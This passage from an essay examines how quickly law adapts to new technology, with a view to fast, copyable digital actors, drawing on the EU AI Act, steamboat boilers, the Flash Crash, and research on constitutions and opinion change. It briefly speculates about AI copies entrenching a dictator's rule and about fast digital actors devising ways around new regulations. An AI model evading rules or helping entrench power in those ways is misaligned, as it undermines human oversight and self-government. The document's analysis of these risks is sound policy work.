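| It starts to do harm | Ownership of the air would have blocked flights | Hospitals wait for approval of extra copies during an emergency |

An old rule isn't necessarily obsolete, whether its age is measured in calendar or subjective time. A ban on fraud could still work after 20,000 subjective years. Deciding whether a rule is obsolete also requires a judgment about its purpose. Inspectors can measure how many companies obey a rule that an employee must approve copies, but people may disagree about what the rule is for. Software can replace the employee if the purpose is to catch faulty copies, but not if it is to keep humans in charge.

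Salvador adds that lawmakers need not revise every obsolete rule. Revision costs time and money, and there may be no better alternative yet.

### Commitment against flexibility

Companies may invest less in research if they expect lawmakers to change the law once the research succeeds. *Legal Institutions, Innovation and Growth* (Anderlini, Felli and colleagues, 2011) models this problem mathematically. In a *rigid* legal system, lawmakers choose one law before they know whether a new technology will succeed, and courts apply it in either case. In a *flexible* system, lawmakers wait to see which technology is in use and then choose the law that suits it.

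In the model, the law sets *a*, the amount of a risky activity a company may carry out. A more permissive law sets a higher *a*, which raises the company's profits. Researchers sell their invention to the company, so they invest more if they expect the law to be permissive once the new technology exists. Their chance of success is *ka*, where *k* depends on how productive the research is and how profitable the invention would be.

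Each unit of activity gives the public a net benefit *v* = *A*²/4 − *λ*, where *A* is the technology's productivity and *λ* is the harm it does to others. Let *v*₀ be the net benefit of the old technology and *v*₁ that of the new one, which the model assumes is higher. Flexible lawmakers allow as much activity as possible if *v* is positive and as little as possible if it is negative. Rigid lawmakers must choose a single *a* to maximise expected welfare:

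*ka* × *av*₁ + (1 − *ka*) × *av*₀.

The table applies the model to invented numbers. A strict law allows 2 units of activity, a permissive law allows 3, and *k* is 0.3. Research therefore succeeds 60% of the time if researchers expect a strict law and 90% of the time if they expect a permissive one.

| Stage of the technology | *v*₀ | *v*₁ | Welfare, flexible system | Welfare, rigid system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
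| Early | −10 | −1 | −9.2 | −5.7 |
| Intermediate | −10 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Mature | 1 | 4 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

At the early stage, the new technology is much safer than the old one but still does more harm than good. Flexible lawmakers would regulate it strictly once it existed, so researchers who foresee this invest less. Rigid lawmakers can promise a permissive law and keep the promise. The public then suffers more harm from each technology but is much more likely to get the safer one.

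At the intermediate stage, the old technology needs a strict law and the new one needs a permissive law, and only the flexible system can provide both. At the mature stage, a permissive law suits both technologies, so the two systems give the same result.

In the model, the flexible system never does worse than the rigid one if the law does not affect research's chance of success. The rigid system has another drawback. Its lawmakers have one law for two situations, so they gain by making one of them nearly certain. They may therefore discourage research almost completely or encourage more of it than would be ideal.

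Anderlini and colleagues assume that lawmakers want what is best for the public and know how each law would affect it. Dickinson disputes both assumptions. The early-stage result also depends on a promise to treat innovators permissively, so it doesn't support making strict early rules permanent.

The first laws on fast digital actors would probably be passed during the early stage. A government might promise companies that they could copy their agents freely, to encourage research into safer ones. But the technology could reach the intermediate stage within months, and the promise would then protect the dangerous old agents too. A promise that expired on a set date might avoid this, but it would have to last long enough for companies to recover their investment.

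### Rules built to be revised

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Dickinson and Frazier recommend one for any new AI statute, so that its supporters have to show it works. They also recommend *sunrise clauses*, which delay a law until, for example, an agency has the staff and tests to enforce it. A third device is a compulsory review, with legislators deciding in advance who will judge the law and by what measures. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians will adopt much of this, since voters reward visible action more than careful experiments.

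A sunset clause ends a law unless it is renewed, so inaction removes the law instead of preserving it. In the earlier example of three veto players, an attempt to repeal an ordinary law would succeed one time in eight. An attempt to renew an expiring law would have the same chance, so the law would usually lapse.

Legislatures often renew expiring laws. Congress set 16 of the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, but later made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending the other two until they lapsed in March 2020. The US cap on liability for nuclear accidents began in 1957 as a ten-year measure and is still in force. Texas gives its state agencies expiry dates too. Since 1977, its legislature has abolished several dozen agencies but renewed most of those it reviewed. Congress did, however, let the federal ban on assault weapons expire in 2004 after ten years.

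These cases are too few and too different to give a general rate of repeal, but they suggest that a sunset clause helps whichever side is better organised when the law is due to expire. Security agencies and the nuclear industry wanted their laws renewed, while the gun lobby wanted the ban to end. Regular expiry dates also give companies regular chances to lobby. Anderlini and colleagues cite a model by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn in which owners of old technology win protection more easily when legislators can change the law freely.

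A law can stay in force for a long time even if it has frequent renewal dates. If it comes up for renewal every five years and the legislature renews it nine times out of ten, it will last 50 years on average. Even a single five-year term would outlast the em era in Hanson's scenario. Legislators could instead have the law expire after a particular event, such as the ten-millionth copy of an agent, but a company that disliked the law would then have a reason to make copies faster.

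### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses all three approaches. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough that an em might qualify. Its rules for general-purpose models are more precise. If developers use more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations to train such a model, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and they must meet extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

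The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one during the negotiations, which were still going on when ChatGPT came out. They expected the chapter's compute threshold to go out of date, so they gave the Commission power to amend it as algorithms and hardware improve. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, has three months to object to an amendment and can extend that by another three. The power to amend has, in effect, a sunset clause of five years, but it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it.

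At a speed factor of 1,000, digital actors would experience three months as 250 years. Three months is still much quicker than passing another AI Act, since the existing one took more than three years from the first draft.

Dickinson and Frazier criticise similar thresholds in American state bills, including California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Legislators meant these thresholds for the largest models, but many other models have passed them or soon will. If the largest training runs quadrupled in size every year, a threshold set at the maximum would be 1/64 of the new maximum after three years. A fixed threshold can also cover too few models, because better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less computation.

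The threshold measures how much computation went into training a model, so raising or lowering it would still not account for how fast the model runs or how many copies are at work. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, but its officials would first have to notice the model.

The Act has already changed once, though not through that power. Its duties for *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. An amending law known as the Omnibus postponed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The new dates still stood in early October.

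The duties were delayed because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show compliance were not ready. The Commission had originally proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, and no later than the two new dates. That would have been a sunrise clause of the kind Dickinson and Frazier recommend.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, also pressed for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused within days, but proposed a delay in November. Companies supply many of the experts who write the technical standards, so industry had some control over how late the standards were.

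But the companies did not get everything they wanted. Their letter also asked to pause the duties for general-purpose models, and those duties went ahead anyway. The Omnibus even added bans, including one on AI-generated intimate images.

The most likely explanation for the delay is that late standards gave companies a good argument for something they already wanted. The EU postponed the high-risk duties because it was not ready, and legislators could not have learned from how the duties worked in practice, because no company had yet had to comply with them. Job applicants and others whom the duties would protect also have to wait up to 16 months longer. If legislators postpone the duties again after the standards are ready, industry influence will be the better explanation.

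The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, roughly a fifth of the time the Act had taken. It was faster partly because changing a few dates is simpler than writing a new law, and partly because few companies had yet built their business around the high-risk duties, so hardly anyone had a reason to defend them. Weakening the same duties after ten years could be much harder, because auditors would by then earn a living from them and large companies could afford to comply more easily than their rivals.

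## How quickly law has adapted to new technology

The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act and about eight months to postpone part of it. Earlier technologies give a rough standard for judging whether that is slow. The table gives four dates for each technology: when it came into wide use, when it first caused a serious harm or dispute, when lawmakers first responded, and when they made the rule that settled the matter. A rule counts as settling the matter if people then worked under it for at least a decade, whether or not they liked it.

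| Case | Wide use | First serious harm or dispute | First legal response | Rule that settled it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1820s | 1816, the *Washington* explodes | 1838, first federal Act | 1852, second federal Act | 19 years, until a broader Act in 1871 |
| Steam and motor vehicles on roads, Britain | 1860s (steam), 1900s (cars) | 1834, a steam carriage explodes near Paisley | 1861, weight and speed limits | 1865, the Red Flag Act | 31 years |
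| Motor vehicle safety, US | 1910s | 1899, a car kills a pedestrian in New York | 1901, speed limits in Connecticut | 1966, federal safety Act | 60 years so far |
| Aircraft over private land, US | 1920s | 1923, a landowner sues in Minnesota | 1926, federal Act on air commerce | 1946, *United States v. Causby* | 80 years so far |
| Stored email, US | 1990s | 1990, the Secret Service seizes unread email | 1986, Electronic Communications Privacy Act | The same Act | 24 years in practice, longer on paper |
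| Automated share trading, US | 2000s | 6 May 2010, the Flash Crash | 10 June 2010, circuit breakers | 2012, price bands | 14 years so far |

The first response took from 35 days to 27 years, and for email it came before the first well-known dispute. In four of the six cases, the rule that settled the matter came more than 20 years after the first harm. But the delays had different causes, and some delays did little damage.

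### Steamboat boilers

High-pressure boilers made it practical to carry passengers upstream on the Mississippi, but they sometimes burst. After an explosion in New York harbour in 1824, the House of Representatives considered a bill on boiler safety but did not pass it. Many members doubted that Congress should interfere with private business, and engineers disagreed about why boilers exploded. One theory was that red-hot iron turned the water into explosive gas.

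In 1830 the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate why steam boilers exploded. The historian John Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), treats this as the beginning of federal support for technical research. The Institute's experiments disproved the theory that gas caused the explosions and pointed to more ordinary causes, such as weak metal and low water. The Institute recommended regular inspections with pressure tests.

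Congress did not pass a law regulating steamboats until July 1838, a few months after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law required boiler inspections every six months, but it didn't specify how to test a boiler or require inspectors to know anything about boilers. Owners paid the inspectors for each inspection. If a boiler exploded, the law presumed that the owner had been negligent. In 1848 the commissioner of patents estimated that more than 230 explosions since 1816 had killed over 2,500 people.

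The Act of 1852 was much more precise. Inspectors had to test each passenger boat's boilers with water at one and a half times their working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Engineers and pilots needed licences. Explosions became less common over the next few years, although the worst, on the *Sultana* in 1865, killed more than 1,100 people.

The 36-year delay had at least two parts. For about 20 years, nobody could have written a good rule because nobody knew what made boilers burst. The next 16 years of delay were political, as Congress mostly ignored the Institute's advice. Fast software might shorten the first part, though the Institute had to burst real boilers to get its answer. The case also counts against Dickinson's preference for general law, because boilers kept exploding even though courts could award damages for negligence throughout those years.

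The Supreme Court adapted one old rule to the steamboat. In 1825 it had ruled, following English practice, that federal maritime law applied only to tidal waters. Steamboats then turned the Great Lakes and the western rivers into major trade routes, and the Court overruled itself in the early 1850s in a case about a collision on Lake Ontario. Novak (2022), in *Willard Hurst, Technological Change, and the Transformation of American Public Law*, recounts how the legal historian Willard Hurst used this case to show how machines changed the law. Hurst also thought that problems caused by machines increasingly needed statutes and government agencies because common law was not enough, a view that the history of steamboat boilers supports well.

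### Cars and aircraft

Parliament wrote the Red Flag Act for heavy steam engines that pulled loads along country roads and frightened horses. Each engine needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag requirement, but someone still had to walk 20 yards ahead.

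Petrol cars reached Britain in the mid-1890s, and the Act covered them too. Within about two years, Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons from the walking escort and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour. Most of the rule's 31 years had passed before there were any cars for it to obstruct, though it is now famous as an absurdly old law. Once cars arrived, car makers and wealthy motorists organised against the rule and soon won. A rule's age is therefore a poor measure of how long lawmakers take to respond to a new technology.

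American states regulated drivers quickly, with speed limits, licences and traffic signals. Courts sometimes kept to the old law for longer. In a 1908 case that Novak also mentions, a Massachusetts court held that towns didn't have to make their roads safe for cars, because the legislature had been thinking of horses and carriages when it wrote the statute on road repairs.

For decades, most lawmakers blamed crashes on bad driving. The federal Act of 1966 instead let an agency set safety standards for the cars themselves. It followed Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, at a time when crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year. Much of the 67-year gap in the table was therefore the time people took to see car design as a legal problem. The agency was also slow. It first proposed a standard for automatic crash protection in 1969, but airbags did not become compulsory in all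 new cars until the 1998 models, after Congress had ordered them. The repeal that the Supreme Court rejected in 1983 came during this delay.

Thomas Causby, who brought the case about aircraft, raised chickens near an airfield at Greensboro, North Carolina, which military planes used during the Second World War. The planes came in about 67 feet above his house. The frightened chickens flew into the walls, about 150 of them died, and he gave up the business. He sued the government for taking his property without paying for it.

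In 1946 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour by five votes to two. It rejected the old doctrine that landowners own the air up to the heavens, but held that they own as much of it as they can occupy or use. It also held that the government must pay if flights are so low and frequent that they directly interfere with the use of the land. The Court did not state a height in feet, and the ruling has lasted for 80 years. It is the best example here of a general principle surviving technological change, although delivery drones now fly at heights where it is unclear how the ruling applies.

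Airlines could operate before the ruling because Congress had declared in 1926 that the public had a right to fly above minimum safe altitudes. Passenger services grew for 20 years while lawyers argued about how much of the airspace above their land landowners owned. A long delay in settling a legal question may do little harm if people can carry on in the meantime.

### Stored email

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 was an early response to email, which few Americans used at the time. A 1985 report by Congress's technology office had warned that existing law hardly protected email. Under the Act, police needed a warrant to read a message that a provider had stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, they could use a subpoena or a court order that required less evidence than a warrant.

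This distinction made some sense in 1986. Storage was expensive, so most people downloaded their messages, and Congress assumed that anyone who left a message on a provider's computer for six months had abandoned it. In 2004 Google's Gmail began to offer a gigabyte of free storage, and people started to keep their old messages there. The law still gave messages older than six months less protection than newer ones, even though leaving a message on a server no longer suggested that its owner had abandoned it.

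In 2010, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email, however old the email is. Investigators had obtained about 27,000 emails without a warrant from the provider used by Steven Warshak, who sold herbal supplements. The emails could still be used against Warshak at trial because the investigators had relied in good faith on the Stored Communications Act.

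The decision was binding in only four states, but the large email companies began demanding warrants nationwide. Congress has been slower. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant for all stored email, but the Senate did not pass the bill. Some regulators objected because they can issue subpoenas but cannot obtain criminal warrants. The 180-day distinction was still in the statute in 2025.

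The text thus survived for at least 15 years after it stopped having much effect, which a count of repeals and amendments would not show. The case also shows the risk of acting early, because Congress regulated email before most people used it and based a precise rule on the price of storage.

### Automated share trading

Share trading is the closest precedent for fast digital actors. By 2010, firms whose programs could respond in under a thousandth of a second accounted for about half of American share trading. Their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), still worked through meetings, written rules and public comments.

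Two weeks after share prices plunged on 6 May 2010, Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, described the plunge to a Senate committee in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*. Prices had been falling all day, and by 2:42 p.m. the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down 3.9%. In the next five minutes it lost another 573 points, or about 5.5%, and then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. Shares in Procter & Gamble fell by about 36% at one stage, and one stock that had opened above $40 traded for a penny.

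Dealers who had to quote a price at all times sometimes offered to buy at prices as low as a penny, which they never expected anyone to accept. The penny trades happened when the better offers disappeared and automated orders to sell at the best available price took these offers instead. Schapiro thought that if people had been involved, they would probably have stopped the trades.

The trigger was a large sale of *futures*, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. According to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the commission that regulates futures, one institution had used a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth over $4 billion, when buyers were already scarce. The contracts tracked the same large companies as the stock market, and as their price fell, other programs sold the underlying shares.

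An automatic control in the futures exchange's software was the first thing to halt the fall. At 2:45 p.m. it stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the price began to recover. The stock exchanges had an older safeguard, introduced after the crash of 1987, that halted the whole market if the Dow fell by 10%. It did not take effect because the largest fall was 9.16%. Under the rules of the time, even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m.

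The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in individual stocks when their prices moved sharply. But other exchanges had no such control, and some people told the SEC that orders went there instead. Slowing trading at only one exchange may have made matters worse.

That evening, exchange officials agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60% away from the last price before the plunge, which affected 326 securities. The cancellations rescued sellers who had received a penny a share, but also took profits from people who had bought while others were leaving the market.

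The SEC then worked on automatic limits that would stop trading when prices moved too far, and on better records that would let officials find out afterwards who had done what. The table shows how long each step took.

| Time since the crash | Automatic limits | Oversight by people |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days | Exchanges propose circuit breakers | Investigators publish preliminary findings |
| 20 days | | SEC proposes a consolidated audit trail |
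| 35 days | SEC approves the circuit breakers | |
| About 5 months | | Investigators publish their final report |
| About 2 years | SEC approves price bands | SEC adopts the audit-trail rule |
| About 3 years | Price bands begin | |
| About 5 years | | Prosecutors charge a trader over the crash |
| 6.5 years | | SEC approves the plan for the audit trail |
| 14 years | | Exchanges report that the audit trail is complete |

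The new *circuit breakers* paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. The SEC (2010) approved them on 10 June and allowed them to start the next day. They initially covered only the large companies in the S&P 500 index and were due to expire in December. In September the SEC extended them to another index of about a thousand companies and to some exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like shares.

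This was unusually quick for a federal rule. Schapiro called the heads of the exchanges together on the Monday after the crash, and the public had ten days to comment. The exchanges already ran software that matched buyers with sellers, so they could add a pause without building much. Nobody had a large stake in keeping the old arrangement, and the rule was only a pilot.

The circuit breakers could respond to a bad trade only after it had happened. Their replacement, *limit up-limit down*, prevents the trade. Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC Approves New Circuit Breakers to Control Market Volatility* explains that the new system sets a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For the most heavily traded stocks, the band extends 5% either side, so if one has averaged $40, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for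 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The SEC approved the bands on 31 May 2012. They began in April 2013, again as a pilot, and became permanent in 2019.

The bands also caused trouble on 24 August 2015, when the market opened sharply lower and they triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Dealers could not work out what funds holding the paused shares were worth, and the prices of some funds fell much further than the value of their holdings. The exchanges later adjusted how trading restarts after a pause. Automatic limits can act before anyone understands the problem, but people still have to set and correct them.

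### The audit trail

Investigating the crash was slow partly because the records were poor. Investigators had to sort through more than 17 million trades from a single hour, and exchanges kept different records. FINRA (2026), the body that oversees American brokers, says the existing data was not enough to reconstruct all the orders waiting on the exchanges that day. The SEC therefore ordered a *consolidated audit trail*, a single database that tracks every order in shares and listed options from start to finish.

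The SEC's staff had begun work on the audit trail in the summer of 2009, before the crash. Schapiro told the senators that officials would be able to see most of the data they needed in real time, but the rule the SEC adopted in 2012 gave firms until the next morning to report. The exchanges missed their first deadline to start reporting, in November 2017, and later replaced the contractor building the system. In May 2020 the SEC set new deadlines with financial penalties. The exchanges did not report the system complete until 15 July 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

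The amount of data explains some of the delay. The plan's estimate was more than 58 billion records a day, and the actual number has been much higher. The SEC estimated in 2016 that the system would cost about $56 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million.

SIFMA (2026), the trade association for brokers and investment banks, mostly blames the way the system is run. The SEC decides what the system must record but doesn't pay for it. The exchanges run it by committee, and the brokers pay at least 80% of the cost without a vote. SIFMA wants its members to pay less, so its account is not neutral. But the exchanges and FINRA also disagreed among themselves, and in July 2025 a court struck down the SEC's first plan for sharing the costs.

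Privacy caused another dispute. The original plan was to record investors' names, addresses and other personal details, but the SEC has since removed these from the system. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* notes that Project 2025, a conservative policy programme, called for abolishing the system. On 20 November 2026 the SEC instead proposed to run it directly and pay for it from the agency's own budget. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* says that firms would keep reporting much the same information. Atkins (2026) had already warned in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* that a transfer would probably not be complete until late 2027.

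Other kinds of human oversight were slow too. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing huge orders that he meant to cancel. A judge sentenced him in 2020. The futures regulator proposed in 2015 to make more automated traders register and to give its staff easier access to their source code. Traders objected strongly, and the regulator dropped the plan in 2020.

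The audit trail and the circuit breakers are both software, but the audit trail took 14 years because hundreds of firms had to change their own systems, and rival organisations had to agree on who would pay and what the database could contain. The circuit breakers only required a few exchanges to agree on two numbers. A similar difference seems likely among rules for fast digital actors. Data centre operators could agree quickly on an automatic limit on how many copies of an agent may start in an hour, but a shared register of what every copy has done would raise the same disputes that delayed the audit trail.

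### The lifespans of constitutions and statutes

Cases about particular technologies don't show how long laws usually last. The largest study of constitutions, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) by the political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, covers more than 900 national constitutions written since 1789. It estimates how the chance of replacement changed with a constitution's age, its contents and the country's circumstances. A typical constitution lasted about 19 years, which makes the US Constitution a rare exception.

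By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson proposed the same figure in 1789. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years. He believed that one generation had no right to bind the next, so he concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time.

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tended to last longer when they were fairly easy to amend, when a wide range of groups had taken part in writing or approving them, and when they were detailed rather than general. They think detail helps because groups that have bargained over the details have more reason to defend the result and less left to quarrel about later. Coups, changes of regime and new constitutions in neighbouring countries made replacement more likely.

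These are correlations, and stable countries may find it easier to write inclusive and detailed constitutions. A constitution's rules can also outlast it, because a new constitution often copies much of the old text. And a constitution that stays in force can still change a great deal through amendment and interpretation.

What the 19-year figure implies for a world of fast digital actors depends on whether a constitution's risk of ending follows calendar time or economic growth. Suppose half of all constitutions end within 19 years, at a constant rate. If the risk follows calendar time, about 93% would survive the two years of Hanson's em era. If it follows economic growth, only about two in a million would, because the economy would double 24 times in those two years, compared with about 1.3 times in 19 years at its present growth rate.

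The causes the study identified do not settle the matter. A coup can happen as fast as the people or systems carrying it out can act, but some constitutions cannot change until after an election. In a mixed society of humans and digital actors, threats to the constitution would probably arise at digital speed, while amendments would move at human speed. Since easy amendment helped constitutions last, this difference in speed is a reason to expect more of them to be overthrown than reformed.

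Ordinary statutes are harder to study because Congress can repeal one section of a law, add three others and keep the title. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan measured how long important federal laws passed between 1954 and 2002 lasted before Congress significantly amended them. Political conditions at the time a law passed affected how long it lasted. For example, Congress was more likely to amend laws passed under divided government, perhaps because they contained awkward compromises.

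In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed the federal domestic spending programmes that Congress created from 1971 to 2003. They found that many ended, although people often say that government programmes last for ever. A programme was more likely to end when the parties' shares of seats in Congress had changed since it began.

Both studies suggest that changes in who holds power greatly affect whether a statute lasts. American elections happen on fixed dates, so if fast digital actors could not vote or stand for office, this source of legal change would keep its present pace.

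### How representative these cases are

People write about boilers and email because the law failed to handle them, and they rarely write about technologies that caused no legal trouble. Bennett Moses gives the example of the electric can opener, which saved time without requiring any change in the law. She also objects to describing law and technology as competitors in a race, since neither is a single thing that moves at a measurable speed. She argues that legal problems arise mainly when a technology makes new kinds of conduct possible.

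Law can seem slower to adapt than it is if historians write mostly about the slow cases. In a hypothetical set of 100 technologies, lawmakers take two years to deal with 90 and 30 years to deal with the other ten, so the average delay is 4.8 years. If historians write about five of the slow cases and three of the quick ones, the average in their books is 19.5 years.

By Bennett Moses's argument, a factory that makes the same product slightly faster rarely needs a new law. If most digital actors did familiar work at high speed, Epstein could be right that old rules would still suit them. But she accepts that many small improvements can together change an economy enough to require new laws, and this could happen quickly in a society of ems.

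It is also a mistake to ignore cases in which lawmakers reacted too soon or too harshly, such as the lift laws Dickinson describes. He also notes that members of Congress proposed over 150 bills on AI in 2023 and 2024. Very few became law. Dickinson was looking for overreactions, so his examples are selected too. Neither kind of list can show how often lawmakers get the timing right.

The length of each delay also depends on the dates chosen. Programs that automatically sold as prices fell had already worsened the stock market crash of 1987. If the count for automated trading starts then, the price bands took 25 years instead of two. The two oldest technologies in the table had the slowest first responses and the newest had the fastest, but six hand-picked cases can't establish a trend.

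The largest difference between these cases and the future is how quickly actors may devise new strategies. Regulators have already dealt with trading programs that can respond more than 1,000 times faster than a person can press a key, but people write the strategies those programs follow and may need weeks to write another. A fast digital actor might study a new rule for the equivalent of centuries of human thought and then invent a way around it, which no program did when the price bands began.

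### Implications for the four views

This history suggests that law would fall behind mainly where rules need many parties to share costs or information. Simple limits can arrive within weeks of a disaster, but even 35 days is a long time for actors that can be copied. Exploding boilers killed about 80 people a year, so each year of delay did limited harm, which would not be true of a faulty agent that a company had copied a million times. The five-second pause helped on the afternoon of the Flash Crash because the futures exchange had installed it beforehand.

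The view that early rules would become permanent has less support. Most constitutions have been short-lived, and the walking escort for cars disappeared soon after it began to matter. But *Causby* and the 1966 car safety law have lasted for generations, and the 180-day rule survived a unanimous House vote to remove it. None of this tests the central claim of *AGI and Lock-in*, because no past government had loyal AI systems to enforce its laws. The history shows only that ordinary entrenchment has usually failed to make rules permanent.

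Software enforced the circuit-breaker rule, but people proposed it, commented on it and approved it, so it gives only limited support to the expectation that legal change will speed up. Thompson's argument about cheaper lawsuits fits the email case better. Twenty-four years passed before an appeals court clearly rejected the email rule, and six of those came after free storage had made it indefensible. If more defendants had been able to afford such a challenge, one might have succeeded sooner. Cheaper lawsuits would have helped steamboat passengers much less, because they needed inspectors and pressure tests.

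How a rule was worded clearly mattered, but neither general nor detailed wording was always better. The precise boiler law of 1852 worked where the vague one of 1838 had failed, but the precise 180-day rule for email has lasted far less well than the broad principle in *Causby*. Congress set the numbers in the 1852 law after experiments had shown what made boilers burst, whereas it set the 180 days before anyone knew how people would use email. The designers of the circuit breakers also had to guess at their numbers, but they made the rule a pilot with an expiry date and replaced it within three years. A temporary rule like this is the most promising model in the table for a technology that nobody yet understands, provided somebody can choose better numbers before the old ones do harm.

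## Participants who do not die and can be copied

Jefferson derived his 19-year limit on laws from how soon people die, but digital actors need not die. If old rules disappear mostly because their supporters die, the first laws in a world of digital actors could last far longer than laws do now. If rules disappear because people change their minds, it matters less whether anyone dies.

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes death as a natural limit on entrenched power. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI system to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted forever without outside interference.

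Rulers who did die could still design their successors. Children often grow up to disagree with their parents, but MacAskill expects most of the beings created after AGI to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. A dictator would not need to watch a population designed to support him. A free society could also entrench the moral views of its day by building each new generation to share them. People might also learn to edit their own minds, so that a religious zealot could choose to become permanently certain of his beliefs.

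Stalin's death changed less than this argument suggests. His successors ended the mass terror, but the Communist Party ruled for another 38 years. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. It is also unclear whether copies of a dictator would stay loyal to him, since every copy of Stalin, for example, would have his history of killing rivals.

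### When leading scientists die

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, and MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work the same way. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested Planck's idea by studying 452 eminent US life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research.

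Azoulay and colleagues took each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life and used software to find related papers by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts. They treated each set of related papers as a small research field, which gave them 3,076 fields. They compared these with 31,142 fields led by similar scientists who were still alive, matching them on the scientist's age and the original paper's journal, year and citations.

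After a scientist's death, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the field than predicted from the comparison, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, the increase had offset the decrease. Most of the extra papers came from people who had not worked in the field before, and they drew on newer research. The increase was largest, at about 38%, for papers in the top 1% by citations.

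Few of the dead scientists had been in a position to keep outsiders out. In their last five years, only three had sat on the panels that award federal health research grants, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. In fields where the scientist's former co-authors sat on grant panels, there was no sign that outsiders published more after the death, although there were too few such fields to be sure. An em scientist could leave behind copies of itself that are even more committed to the old approach than co-authors would be.

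The outsiders published no more in total than before, because they wrote less in other fields. The deaths therefore changed the direction of research more than its amount. Most of the effect came from scientists who died relatively young. Azoulay and colleagues do not claim that the change benefited society, since a dominant figure may help a new field become established. They also note that earlier studies found little evidence that older scientists were slower to accept revolutionary theories.

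The 8.6% increase suggests that living leaders slow change but don't stop it. They might slow it more in law, because a scientist can publish an unpopular idea without a vote, while a legislator needs a majority to repeal a statute.

### How public opinion changes

Opinion in a country can shift because individuals change their views or because younger generations replace older ones. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) measured both effects in one of the largest shifts on record. It used 39,772 answers to the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972. The share who said that sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018.

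They estimated how acceptance varied with a person's year of birth and with the year of the survey. Multiplying the effect of the survey year by the number of years gives the change among people born at the same time. Multiplying the effect of the birth year by the rise in the average birth year gives the change due to replacement. The table shows the results in percentage points, with a separate estimate for each period.

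| Period | Change among people born at the same time | Change due to replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

Over the whole period, changes of mind account for about 58% of the shift and replacement for 37%. The two don't add up to 100% because the method fits straight lines to a trend that was not straight. The method also cannot separate the effects of growing older from those of living through the same events. The question was about relationships, not marriage, but the sociologist Dawn Baunach found a similar split for views on same-sex marriage, with replacement accounting for about a third.

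Replacement mattered even though it accounted for the smaller part of the change. If the adults of 1973 had all lived on, with nobody joining them, and had changed their minds at the estimated rate, acceptance would have reached only about 39% by 2018, well short of a majority.

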